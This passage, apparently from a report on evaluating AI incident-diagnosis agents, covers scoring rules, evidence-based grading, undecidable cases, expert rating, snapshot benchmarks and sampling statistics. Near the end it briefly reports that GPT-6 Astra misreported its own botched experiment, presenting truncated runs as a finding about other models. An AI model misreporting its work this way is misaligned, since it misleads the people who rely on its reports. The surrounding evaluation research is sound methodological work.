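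The framework's total score gives a weight of 0.30 to diagnosis, 0.30 to repair, 0.20 to detection and 0.20 to causing no new damage. An agent that gets full marks for everything except diagnosis still scores 0.70 out of 1.

| Category the agent chose | Marks for diagnosis | Total, with full marks for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| The true cause | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| A related category, such as the effect | 0.105 | 0.805 |
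| An unrelated category | 0 | 0.70 |

An agent loses 0.30 whether it misdiagnoses the fault or understands it and fails to repair it, so readers need the separate marks for diagnosis and repair to tell which failure produced a total of 0.70. Success in one doesn't imply success in the other. Some of Mendral's fixes, for example, were rejected even though the diagnoses behind them were correct.

The 35% partial credit is also a judgement. An agent that always named the visible effect could earn it every time without finding a single cause, so an evaluator should report how many answers earned partial credit as well as the average score. The evaluator also needs to choose the related categories before the test, because categories added after reading the agent's answers will tend to fit that agent.

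OpenRCA gives partial credit for each requested field that is correct. Its full score counts only the cases in which every requested field is correct, but many cases have just one. Of the 78 failures in the shop's second deployment, 33 have one requested field and only six have all three. A diagnosis can therefore get full marks without stating the fault type.

Partial credit can reverse a ranking, as it did for two versions of Gopal and Krishnan's own agent. They removed a prescribed five-step procedure from the first version's instructions and only the rule that favours the earliest anomaly from the second's. The first version got full marks on more of the 78 cases (22 against 19), but its average partial score was lower (39.3% against 42.0%). The three-case gap is too small to show which version is better.

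### Scoring the evidence behind an answer

An agent can name the right cause without having established it, for example by recognising a familiar pattern or guessing from a short list of permitted answers. Scoring only the answer gives both the same credit as a full investigation.

*Cloud-OpsBench* scores the investigation as well. It contains 754 failures, each with a stored snapshot of the evidence available when the failure happened. Agents investigate the snapshot with ordinary diagnostic commands, and a given command returns the same reply to every agent. For each failure, the benchmark lists the facts an investigation should establish and which of them depend on others.

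In one case, users of a ticket-booking system can't pay. The agent should look up which services the payment service depends on, identify the order service, and request its logs. Those logs could show that the database is rejecting writes because somebody has made it read-only. An agent that answers "read-only database" without these steps gets full marks for the answer but not for the evidence.

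GPT-5 often gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence, in 33.1% of cases on a demonstration web shop and 29.4% on the ticket-booking system. Since none of the 11 models tested exceeded 78% accuracy on the shop or 68% on the booking system, these cases must make up more than two fifths of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on each. Evidence scores can also distinguish agents with similar accuracy. When the researchers put one model, GLM-5.1, into several agent designs, accuracy stayed similar but the share of diagnoses with complete evidence varied substantially.

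A similar benchmark for data pipelines puts a number on how much of the evidence an agent inspected. In Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, software plants a fault in a working pipeline and records which tables, queries or other objects connect it to the visible symptom. These objects form the accepted path. The score, called evidence recall, is

$$\text{Evidence recall} = \frac{\text{objects on the accepted path that the agent inspected}}{\text{all objects on the accepted path}}$$

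In the benchmark's main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million, although nothing has crashed. A shifted date in the exchange-rate table makes the pipeline use the previous day's rates, and the error passes through the payments and revenue tables to the dashboard. An agent that traces the figure back through all three tables has an evidence recall of 1. Another agent identifies the same exchange-rate table after reading little more than the dashboard figure and a log, and has an evidence recall of one third. Its answer is correct but counts as unsupported because its evidence recall is below one half.

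Kwok and colleagues tested seven commercial models twice on each of 64 tasks. On average, a model found the right cause in 48% of attempts, and 18% of its correct answers were unsupported. Requiring evidence lowered every model's score but did not change their ranking. The best model's score fell from 68.8% to 58.6%. In this test, at least, checking the evidence was more useful for deciding how far to trust a model than for choosing between models.

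Kwok and colleagues report that OpenRCA 2.0, a 2026 successor to OpenRCA, makes the same separation for cloud services by adding labels for the causal process to those for the outcome. OpenRCA 2.0 also found that many correct answers lacked support.

### Valid investigations that leave the reference path

One objection to evidence scores is that there is usually more than one way to find a fault. An experienced engineer may recognise the missing cache limit from one line in a log and never open the memory graph. A grader with a single reference path would mark that engineer down for skipping a step they didn't need.

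Kwok and colleagues accept that their score can give valid alternatives too little credit. They reconstructed the links between objects and found that in 7 of 64 tasks (11%), an agent could follow a single shortest route from symptom to cause and still score below the threshold. That is enough to affect a comparison between similar agents.

The unsupported answers also suggest that an agent can sometimes take its diagnosis straight from an error message. All 75 came from failures with an explicit error message. Where the data were wrong but caused no error message, all 105 correct answers had enough support. In tasks where somebody had renamed a column, for example, the error message named the missing column. When Kwok and colleagues made the description of the symptom vaguer, both accuracy and unsupported answers fell.

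In a test of investigative skill, naming the broken part without opening the objects on the accepted path is a shortcut. But an engineer who reads the part's name in an error message has evidence for the diagnosis. Some correct diagnoses labelled "lucky guesses" are probably reasonable inferences from evidence that a score based on that path leaves out. An agent with permission to change the system should still inspect the object before altering it, so the score may suit repair better than diagnosis.

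*Cloud-OpsBench* handles the objection better because it accepts alternative sets of evidence for the same fact and doesn't penalise an agent for establishing independent facts in a different order. It could still penalise an agent for taking a valid route that its makers didn't foresee.

Expert readers can show how much a score for an agent's route differs from a judgement of its result. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on industrial quality-control projects, in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For instance, if a control chart shows that a manufacturing process is unstable, the usual index of how well the process meets its specification is meaningless. The agent should then stop or take another route, which the benchmark calls a no-go decision.

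The automatic score counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues had certified quality experts judge the claims and recommendations in a sample of reports, covering 40 no-go decisions and 20 decisions where the agent should have continued.

| | Correct by the automatic route score | Correct by expert reading |
|---|---|---|
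| No-go decisions (weighted estimate) | 17% | 50% |
| Decisions to continue | 90% | 75% |

The route score marked 32 no-go decisions in the sample as wrong, and 17 of them led to a report with an invalid conclusion or recommendation. In the other 15, the agent withheld the invalid result or used a substitute that the experts accepted. The two scores measure different things, so the 33-point gap between them doesn't only reflect the route score's mistakes. The route score is useful if a forbidden step is expensive or dangerous. For an operational agent that only reads logs, an unnecessary query does little harm, and an owner would care more about what the agent concluded.

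The experts were also stricter than the route score on decisions to continue. They accepted fewer of them, because an agent can follow the right route and then claim more than its results support. Even by the experts' reading, about 47% of the no-go decisions that agents reached rested on invalid evidence, with an interval from 31% to 61%. The objection to reference paths therefore changes the size of the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

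### Whether the evidence determines the cause

Some injected faults leave too little data for even the best investigator to work out the labelled cause. Two different faults may also leave the same traces, so an agent can lose marks for an unlucky guess between them.

A diagnosis in OpenRCA can be hard to score because the data for one case may include the effects of more than one fault. In the shop deployment that Gopal and Krishnan examined, the median gap between injected faults was 26.6 minutes, but an agent receives a 30-minute window of data for each case. Twenty-six of the 70 faults shared their window with another labelled fault, and some other windows probably began with lingering effects of an earlier fault.

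Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate mistakes in reasoning from cases where the data were ambiguous. After their diagnostic agent had answered, an auditing agent received the correct answer and looked for a chain of evidence leading to it. It attributed the mistake to the diagnostic agent's reasoning if it found such a chain, and classified the data as ambiguous if it didn't. It judged the component, the reason and the time separately for each of the 70 cases.

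| Field | Right | Wrong, although the auditor found evidence | Wrong, and the auditor found no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Time of onset | 31 | 38 | 1 |

The auditor called the data ambiguous for only 10 of the 130 wrong fields. This may mean that the agent nearly always had enough evidence but reasoned badly.

But the auditor already knew the answer, and it is much easier to find support for a known answer than to choose between several. Gopal and Krishnan say so themselves and treat the ten as a lower bound. How far above it the true number lies depends on how readily the auditor builds a case for an answer that the evidence doesn't single out. Write $w$ for the share of truly ambiguous fields in which it does so. If it never makes the opposite mistake, then

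$$\text{Ambiguous fields} = \frac{10}{1-w}$$

If $w$ were 50%, 20 of the 130 wrong fields would be ambiguous, and if it were 80%, 50 would be. An evaluator could estimate $w$ by giving the auditor plausible but false answers and counting how often it finds a convincing chain for them.

The auditor can also make the opposite mistake and call a clear case ambiguous. It found only one of the 70 cases ambiguous as a whole, a network fault that makes computers resend data. The relevant measurement existed, but an earlier step had set the threshold for "unusual" so that the measurement wasn't flagged on the machines concerned. The original data may therefore have been clear even though the agent's working copy was ambiguous.

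Gopal and Krishnan had two site reliability engineers check 30 of the auditor's judgements. The engineers agreed with the auditor at least as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.70 and 0.92 with the auditor, 0.63 with each other). But like the auditor, they had seen the correct answer. Their agreement therefore supports the auditor's reading of the evidence, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have reached that answer without already knowing it.

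Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that question. Gopal and Krishnan turned the audit reports into rules about which measurements point to which fault, then gave the rules to the agent to use on the shop's second deployment, whose labels they had not used to write the rules. The agent got full marks on 28 of 78 cases, up from 11. With rules that a model wrote from only the list of fault types and measurements, it got full marks on 15. The agent had no access to the answers, so in a good number of cases the evidence was enough for an agent that knew what to look for.

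The agent's best version got full marks on 33 of the 78 cases. Nobody has shown whether the evidence is enough to diagnose the other 45. Experts could test this directly by diagnosing those cases from the agent's data, without seeing the labels, and recording when they can't decide.

### Giving the agent a way to say it can't tell

If some cases can't be decided, an agent needs to be allowed to report that. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system with four possible outcomes: resolved, provisionally resolved, needs more evidence, and stalled. Even when the system stalls, it reports its leading explanation, the alternatives it couldn't rule out, and what to check next.

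The system was tested on 66 real incidents from a large data centre, with engineers' written accounts as the reference. These accounts are called "silver" rather than "gold" because they can be wrong or incomplete. A language model compared each diagnosis with the engineer's account. The full system completed 62 diagnoses and stalled on three, while a version without the record of evidence and alternatives completed 65. The full system's answers still scored higher on average, at 57.7 out of 100 against 51.0.

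In one of the stalled incidents, a surge of connections had overloaded a server and its disks were under strain. The simpler version of the system identified the disks as the cause and ended its investigation. The full system considered an overloaded application more likely and requested one more check to rule out the next most likely cause. Bi, Jiang and colleagues see this as well-judged caution, which is plausible. However, an engineer's account of the cause doesn't show whether the measurements alone were enough to identify it, so three stalled cases can't establish that the system stops at the right times.

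Which agent scores higher can depend on how the evaluator treats cases that the agent's evidence can't settle. Suppose experts who see only that evidence conclude that it settles the cause of 32 of the 40 errors detected in the running example. The other eight have labels based on information the agent didn't have. Two agents each diagnose 20 of the 32 correctly. In the other eight cases, the first agent always names a cause and happens to match the label four times, while the second always answers "can't tell". The first agent wins 24 to 20 if the evaluator scores all 40 answers against the labels, but the second wins 28 to 20 if "can't tell" is counted as the correct answer in those eight cases.

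| Treatment of the eight undecidable cases | Agent that always names a cause | Agent that answers "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Score them against the label | 24 of 40 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Leave them out | 20 of 32 (63%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| Count only "can't tell" as correct | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Benchmarks with injected faults usually score a diagnosis against the label, which favours an agent that guesses over one that answers "can't tell". Counting "can't tell" as correct is safe only if experts have identified the undecidable cases beforehand. Otherwise, an agent could get credit for avoiding difficult cases.

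### What expert grading costs

Experts are a natural choice for judging diagnoses because they can recognise a correct one in unfamiliar words, accept an unusual way of reaching it and notice a missing fact. But the driverless-truck study shows that expert review takes a lot of work and that the result can still be uncertain.

Seegers and colleagues built a system in which several AI agents examine an incident and together produce three ranked explanations and a timeline. They tested it on 12 solved incidents from Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs autonomous trucks. They used so few partly because someone had to work out the true cause of each incident by hand from its fix.

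Two engineers from the team that writes the driving software then rated the output. For each incident, they read the ticket and the fix, rated the timeline for usefulness and clutter, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. That made 60 ratings per engineer. An explanation rated 4 or 5 counted as correct, meaning that it named the right defect and a repair based on it would be made in the right place. A 3 meant that the explanation identified the right subsystem or a real contributing factor, but not the defect.

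One engineer accepted at least one explanation in nine of the 12 incidents. The other did so in four, all among those nine. They gave the same rating to only 31% of the explanations. Much of their disagreement was over adjacent levels of cause, since both engineers rated at least one explanation 3 or higher in eight incidents. They agreed more often on whether the system had found the right area than on whether it had found the defect.

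The small sample adds to the uncertainty. Nine of 12 is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%, and four of 12 is 33%, with an interval of about 10% to 65%. Even after 120 expert ratings, the data are compatible with a system that rarely finds the defect or one that nearly always does. Seegers and colleagues don't report how many hours the ratings took, but they consider the system's median running cost of $8.69 per incident small compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

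Two language models rated the same 60 items and disagreed much as the engineers had. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted an explanation in the same nine incidents as the more generous engineer, although the two gave the same rating to only 28% of the explanations. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted an explanation in five incidents, which was closer to the stricter engineer's result. An evaluator who hired one engineer and used one model to check the result could have reported an acceptable explanation in 75% of incidents or in about 40%, and either figure would have seemed confirmed. Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the explanations, so its leniency may partly reflect a bias toward its own output.

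Once a fix exists, evaluators can check an explanation without an expert by comparing the code locations it names with the files that the fix changed. The results differed from the engineers' judgments in 4 of the 12 incidents. In three, the system pointed to the right file or module but gave an explanation that neither engineer accepted. In the fourth, both engineers accepted the top explanation, but none of its code locations matched any of the 17 files that the fix changed.

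A larger evaluation should probably use automatic matching for the clear cases and have experts review the answers that match on only one of the two fields. Experts should also review a random sample of the clear cases, because an answer can match the label for the wrong reason. At least two experts should rate some of the same answers. With only one expert, Seegers and colleagues would have published either nine or four without knowing that another expert had reached a different figure.

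### What a diagnostic score has to state

A percentage for diagnostic accuracy means little until readers know what counted as correct. For a set of incidents like the payment failure, an evaluator should state four things along with the score:

- The level of cause that the label names. It could be the setting or change that an engineer would reverse, together with the service that contains it. An evaluator who also reports results for the service alone lets readers see how many answers found the right place but not the fault.
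- The alternatives that count as correct. "The new release" and "no cache limit in the payment service" might both earn full marks, while "memory exhaustion" earns partial credit as an effect. The list should exist before the test, and if an expert later accepts an answer that isn't on it, the evaluator should rescore every agent with the longer list.
- The evidence available to the agent. This includes the types of data, the period they cover, any earlier step that filtered them, and whether the agent could see anything written after the repair. If the score also covers the investigation, the evaluator should say which routes it accepts.
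- The treatment of undecidable cases. Readers need to know how many there were, who identified them and whether those people had seen the label. They also need the denominator. An agent that correctly diagnoses 24 of the 40 errors it detected has a diagnostic accuracy of 60%, but it has diagnosed only 48% of the 50 errors that occurred.

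## What a benchmark built from one deployment can show

An evaluator who has decided what counts as a correct diagnosis still needs incidents to test an agent on. Many public benchmarks use faults injected into demonstration systems, but a company with an agent in daily use can also draw on its own past incidents. Datadog, which sells monitoring software for computer systems, built a test set from such incidents for its diagnostic agent, Bits Investigation. Barton gives the company's own account in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*.

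The project began after engineers started giving the agent the name of the service behind each alert. This helped in the few cases they tried, but it also drew in irrelevant data that made other investigations worse, and nobody noticed until the agent was missing causes across the company. Testing each of the agent's tools separately didn't catch such problems, because the mistakes came from how the agent combined their results. Rerunning old investigations on the live system failed too, because the system had changed and the data had expired.

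### From incident to test case

In Barton's example, Kubernetes kills a container that has run out of memory. Before the incident can serve as a test case, someone has to select it, remove private data, store the evidence, write a label and choose a scoring rule.

Datadog's engineers first selected incidents by hand from the company's own alerts, but this took too many hours and covered too few kinds of failure. They then began using customers' feedback on the agent's investigations, and the rate of new cases rose about tenfold. This feedback exists only for incidents the agent investigated, so these cases can test diagnosis but can't show how many incidents the agent never looked at.

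In *REPORT-OPS*, Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026) test their agent, which writes and explains operational reports for NERSC, a US supercomputing centre. Incident records may contain private data, so they deleted personal identifiers, passwords and unrelated conversation from their test cases, but kept system names, measurements and dates. They also cut free text down to what the reference answer needs, which probably makes the cases easier by removing distractions.

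Deleting data can also change the right answer. In one query, the agent has to find the username behind a faulty program in a January 2026 outage, and the correct response is that the evidence doesn't identify it. If an original record contained the username and the evaluator removed it, "can't tell" would become the correct answer for the test, so the label has to match the cleaned evidence.

Monitoring data expire, so the evaluator has to decide early what evidence to keep in a snapshot. For the killed container, Datadog's snapshot stores the queries for memory measurements, container logs and records of new releases, not the raw data. The platform later uses the snapshot to build a simulated environment where the agent investigates.

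The label states the root cause. Bits, the agent being evaluated, drafts it from the customer's feedback and the evidence, for example by turning "it was slow" into a statement about delays in a particular service. It then builds a causal chain from the alert to the cause. People review drafts whose confidence score falls below a threshold. The time needed to validate a label fell by more than 95% in a week. But when an agent helps write its own reference answers, those answers can miss the same things the agent misses. Customers' feedback is an outside check, but a weak one when it is as vague as "it was slow". Barton mentions studies that compared the drafts with human judgement, but gives no agreement figures.

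The scoring rule originally covered only the agent's conclusion. It now also covers how close the agent came to the right answer, how deeply it investigated and whether it found useful evidence. Datadog also tracks pass@k, which counts a case as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This can make an unreliable agent look better than it is. An agent that solves a case in half its attempts has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, but an engineer on duty may have time for only one.

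### When the agent asks for evidence nobody stored

Datadog's first snapshots held only evidence connected with the root cause, and the agent looked more accurate in the tests than in real investigations. The team widened the snapshots to include components that shared a platform, team or alert with the failing one, or had a similar name, but much of the old data had expired by then. Barton calls storage a "one-way door" because nobody can reconstruct evidence that has gone. The team discarded many early cases and regenerated what it could. The number of cases fell by 35% and the pass rate by roughly 11%.

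The lower pass rate fits Barton's explanation that the narrow snapshots had made the test too easy. But the set of cases also changed, so the removal of some cases may explain part of the drop. Scoring the agent on the remaining cases with both the narrow and the wide snapshots would separate the two effects. Barton also writes that the wider snapshots made the tests predictive of production behaviour, but does not publish the comparison.

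Losing 35% of the known errors matters when errors are rare. In the running example, the evaluator knows of 46 errors after expert review and would have 30 after the loss. If the agent diagnosed 18 of those 30 correctly, its accuracy would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%.

An agent may ask for something outside the snapshot, however wide it is, such as the network log of a neighbouring service. If the simulated environment returns an empty result, the agent may conclude that nothing happened on the network and rule out the true cause. Konate and colleagues avoid this confusion in their own agent, which records evidence as "missing" if a working source has no matching record and as "unavailable" if the source can't be reached. The agent never treats unavailable evidence as a sign that nothing happened. Six of their queries test this with failed tools.

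A snapshot could also return "not stored" for missing data. This is more accurate than an empty result, but it can leak the answer. Evaluators store evidence near the root cause, so an agent could learn that "not stored" means it is looking in the wrong place. Making some relevant sources unavailable too would weaken this clue.

Gaps in a snapshot can also favour one agent over another. Datadog builds its snapshots partly from the original investigation, so they are more likely to contain what Bits looks for than what a differently designed agent would request. An evaluator can report the share of each agent's requests that were for data missing from the snapshot. If that share is 2% for an established agent and 20% for a new one, the new agent's lower score may be due to the snapshot.

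Stored evidence can't show how a system would respond to a repair. To find out whether rolling back a release restores the service, an evaluator needs a running system, like those in *SREGym*.

### Gains that come from the choice of incidents

Odmark and colleagues, whose Kubernetes framework gives partial credit for naming an effect, found a selection error in their earlier work. Their agent, which had run on a production system for six months, writes an account of each incident and looks up similar accounts when a new incident occurs. An analysis of a month of production runs had found that the agent did 19% better when it retrieved relevant past incidents.

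The agent could retrieve a relevant incident only if it had already dealt with a similar one, so the comparison was between familiar incidents and new ones. If an agent solved 85% of familiar incidents and 66% of new ones, with or without retrieval, then retrieval would appear to add 19 points in this comparison despite having no effect.

For a proper control, Odmark and colleagues injected three faults, each 20 times with the lookup on and 20 times with it off. To turn it off, they gave the past incidents random positions in the search index, so none counted as similar enough to the new incident for the agent to see it. The average score was 0.801 with the lookup and 0.762 without it. The gain had shrunk to 3.9 points and was not statistically significant.

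The first analysis used production incidents and the second used three injected faults, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the selection bias alone. The second result also does not show that the lookup is useless. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10, and one fault, a missing entry in a stored secret, showed a significant gain of 5.8 points.

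Odmark and colleagues wrote down in advance what they would do with each possible result. Significant gains on two of the three faults would have justified continuing as planned. If only one fault showed a significant gain, they had committed to a limited release and to postponing further investment in collecting past incidents. This rule kept them from presenting a mixed result as a success.

Datadog looks for the hardest incidents to include in its benchmark, partly by searching negative feedback, because the team learns from failures what to improve. As with any sample enriched for hard cases, the pass rate doesn't estimate success in daily use unless the evaluator weights the cases.

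A benchmark built from incidents that a deployed agent failed is unfair to that agent, and weighting the cases can't fix this. Suppose two agents each diagnose 60% of incidents correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. On the incidents the first agent failed, its stored answers score zero while the second agent scores 60%, so the second looks far better even though the two are equally good. To compare agents, the evaluator needs cases chosen without regard to whether either agent solved them.

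### More runs or more incidents

The Kubernetes experiments also show how much a small sample can mislead. Odmark and colleagues estimated the effect of the lookup three times for a fault that left a program with too little processor time.

| Runs per condition | Apparent effect on a score from 0 to 1 | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.17 | ±0.26 |
| 20 | +0.091 | ±0.10 |
| 40 | −0.031 | ±0.05 |

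The margins are based on how much scores vary between runs and assume that the first three runs varied as much as the later 20. All three estimates are compatible with no effect, but a reader given only the first might have expected a large gain. For another fault, the lookup appeared to raise the score by 0.41 after three runs, because the three runs without it had happened to time out. After 40 runs, the gain was 0.003.

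Odmark and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs per condition, and 40 for small effects, but even 40 can be too few. Given the variation in their scores, an evaluator would need about 260 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.9 points.

The number of runs needed depends partly on the model. Bi and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex three times on the same 90 diagnostic cases. With a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, it found the right cause in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, all three results were between 86.7% and 87.8%.

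Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the agent's own variability. They can't make up for having few different incidents. Write $k$ for the number of incidents, $n$ for the runs of each, $\tau$ for how much average scores vary between incidents and $\sigma$ for how much scores vary between runs of the same incident. The standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}$$

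Repeating runs on the same incidents reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20 between incidents ($\tau$) and 0.15 between runs of the same incident ($\sigma$). Running 13 incidents 40 times each gives a standard error of 0.056 from 520 runs. Running 68 incidents once each gives 0.030 from 68 runs. A team that wants to know how its agent does in general should therefore collect more incidents. Repeated runs are needed when a team is testing one change on one kind of fault.

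### A system that changes during the test

An agent that learns from its own incidents changes while the evaluator is measuring it. In the Kubernetes framework, each run adds an account that the next run can retrieve. The system's workload and mix of incidents also change. Odmark and colleagues compare this to a coding benchmark in which the competing agents rewrite the tests between submissions. An evaluator can limit the problem by freezing the agent's memory during a test, or by alternating the two conditions so that the same changes affect both.

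A change in the mix of incidents can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 80% of faults caused by new releases and 40% of network faults. If releases cause three quarters of the incidents and network faults the rest, its accuracy is 70%. If releases later cause only half, its accuracy falls to 60%. With separate figures for each kind of fault, an owner can recalculate the overall accuracy for the current mix. Datadog can do this because it sorts its cases by technology, type of problem and difficulty.

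Changes in what a system records can matter even more. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) used two releases of data from the same three demonstration applications to test programs that rank likely causes of failures. The second release had new fault cases and more kinds of measurement, including disk activity.

On one application, a program called BARO ranked the right service first in 84.8% of cases from the first release but only 6.7% of those from the second. In 81 of the 90 new cases, it ranked the database's disk activity first, whatever the fault. The right service was still among its top three in 95.6% of the new cases, but an engineer who followed its first suggestion would nearly always have looked in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues could repeat 18 comparisons between published methods on the second release. In six of them, the method that had previously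 scored higher now scored lower, and five of those six involved BARO.

Datadog runs its full set of cases every week and keeps the score for each case. In one run, a new way of choosing tools made the agent worse overall, although it had looked good on a small subset. The weekly runs catch changes in the agent, but to catch changes in the system, the team also has to keep adding recent incidents and report results on them separately from the old ones.

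### One facility and 68 questions

Konate and colleagues started with 50 scenarios from NERSC's operating records and altered some to make 18 more, giving 68 queries. A typical query asks why use of the Perlmutter supercomputer fell in a certain month. The cause could be weaker demand, maintenance, reserved machines or jobs too large to fit, and the agent has to find evidence that distinguishes between these causes. It can answer, give a qualified answer or withhold a claim.

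The full system passed 68.6% of the queries, averaged over three models, against 7.0% for the best system that only retrieved relevant documents. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect knowledge shared by the reference answers and the agent's rules for which evidence to look for, because the same researchers wrote both. A second author checked every answer against the records, but no outside operator did. Konate and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and make no claim about other facilities.

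The set also has only 13 queries, out of 68, that call for a qualified answer or a refusal. The other 55 call for a full answer, so an agent that never held back would choose the right kind of response 81% of the time. On the 13 queries, the full system gave an unqualified answer in 30 of 39 reports across the three models (76.9%), compared with 32 of 39 (82.1%) without its check on the evidence. A difference of two reports can't show whether the check made the agent more cautious. The stronger evidence for the check is that the share of claims with valid support rose from 40.6% to 90.1%.

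A test drawn from NERSC's records is the relevant one for NERSC, and its narrowness is hardly a fault there. Another computing centre has its own definitions of availability and rules about which source is official. It could copy the procedure, but it would have to write new cases and have an expert verify the evidence for each one. Konate and colleagues think this checking, rather than writing questions, is the main limit on the size of such a benchmark.

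### Pooling cases from many systems

If one system is too narrow, an evaluator can combine cases from several. RCAtlas, the collection behind Bi and colleagues' test of Codex, draws on eight public datasets. As mentioned earlier, 348 of the 542 cases they screened passed. The other 194 failed for these reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Another disturbance before the fault or close to it | 69 |
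| No evidence of the fault in the data | 56 |
| Incomplete data | 38 |
| Fault began too late in the period | 37 |
| Several faults at once, where the dataset promised one | 20 |
| Faulty component, or its data, missing | 14 |
| Failed an initial filter for multi-fault cases | 5 |
| Labels contradicted each other | 8 |

The counts add up to 247 because some cases failed for more than one reason. Many of these rejections keep the marking fair, since an agent shouldn't lose marks over contradictory labels or faults that leave no usable trace. Others remove conditions that are normal in operation. An engineer on duty has to handle an incident even if another one happened a few minutes earlier. The screened collection covers more systems than a single deployment, but it is tidier than any of them, and most of its faults were injected on purpose.

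The final set has 90 cases, and average scores across them don't show the large differences between sources. Codex found the right cause in 77% of all cases, 24 points ahead of the best agent with a prescribed procedure. On the 12 cases from one source, that other agent scored 72% and Codex 67%. With so few cases the reversal may be chance, but Codex's overall lead is still weak evidence that it would do better on a system like that source.

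Hu and colleagues examined such reversals systematically. They ran 16 methods on 11 applications or traffic scenarios from three benchmark families. For each pair of methods and each system $s$, they calculated the lead $\Delta_s$, which is the difference in their scores. The pooled lead is the average of these differences, and the spread is their standard deviation. Here are two comparisons between published methods on the same three applications, with the spread calculated from the separate leads:

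| Comparison | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket | Pooled lead | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO minus CIRCA | +0.064 | +0.144 | +0.232 | +0.147 | 0.084 |
| CausalRCA minus RCD | +0.075 | −0.213 | +0.048 | −0.030 | 0.159 |

BARO's lead is larger than its spread and holds on all three applications. RCD has a small pooled lead over CausalRCA only because of its results on Sock Shop, and CausalRCA is better on the other two. Across all published methods, 14 of the 15 leads larger than their spread held on every application, and six of the eight leads smaller than their spread reversed on at least one.

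This pattern is partly arithmetic. With three systems, no single result can lie more than about 1.15 spreads from the average, so a lead larger than that can't reverse on any of them. The spread summarises whether a lead held on the systems tested, but it doesn't predict whether the lead will hold on a new one. When Hu and colleagues left out one system at a time and used the others to choose between neighbouring methods in the ranking, eight of 36 choices were wrong. These were four of the 19 choices where the lead exceeded the spread and four of the other 17.

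Pooled scores can also contain undetected technical failures. In 49 of 125 cases in one benchmark, a duplicate column heading made CIRCA return the input columns in their original order instead of a diagnosis, without raising an error. When Hu and colleagues removed the duplicate column, CIRCA's accuracy rose from 43.2% to 67.2%. The same benchmark supplied two versions of its measurements, and its program read one while its documentation described the other. On Sock Shop, CIRCA beat RCD by 31.5 points with one version and lost by 9.6 with the other.

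Readers could find such problems if researchers published the output for every case. Hu and colleagues checked 23 papers and could access the released material for 21 of them. None had enough released material to recompute all its main comparisons without rerunning the methods. They recommend that researchers publish these outputs and, when pooling results across systems, report which systems are included, how much results vary across them, what input data was used and how failed cases were handled.

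### What artificial tests leave out

Evaluators who inject faults can know every answer, repeat each case and change one thing at a time, but they usually give up the vague requests, scattered documents and unwritten standards of real work. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep these features in *AlphaEval*, a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business, in fields such as recruitment and technology research. They found partner companies, drew out their requirements, turned these into tasks that a program can run, and repeatedly checked and revised the tasks.

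*AlphaEval* tests finished products instead of models alone. Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, scored 64.41 out of 100 inside Claude Code and 53.45 inside Codex, where it had different tools and instructions. A company that compared only models would miss this 11-point difference. Average scores also ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so the overall score is a poor guide to performance on any one company's work. The benchmark doesn't cover the repair of running systems, and its sample of seven companies can't represent business in general.

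Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that a new model version improved their product, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging it. A small benchmark built from its own work could help such a company even if nobody else could use the results.

Real work also involves people who know whether they would accept the output, and their standard is often higher than that of an automatic check. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, software maintainers would have declined to merge half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a test in which coding agents fix real bugs.

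Staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, graded agents by hand on the institute's own tasks, using the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. They still count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every task.

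Hand grading can reveal mistakes like one GPT-6 Astra made when it had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check for a complete report with plausible numbers might have passed this report.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, and again none met the employee standard. Leading the index therefore didn't mean that a model could do Epoch's work to that standard. Because the tasks come from Epoch, the result is a better guide for Epoch than for another employer.

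The Epoch tasks also change over time. By October, the staff had removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for finding what agents can't yet do, but it lowers the average score. If a model averages 65% on five remaining tasks, keeping a sixth on which it scores 100% would raise its average to about 71%. Anyone comparing editions needs results on the tasks those editions share.

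Evaluators can get some of the control of an artificial test by altering real incidents, as Konate and colleagues did. They kept the request and most of the evidence from a real case and changed one condition, for example by moving an outage outside the period in question. An agent that had blamed the outage should drop that explanation and keep its other claims. The full system's explanations changed correctly only 38% of the time on these tests.
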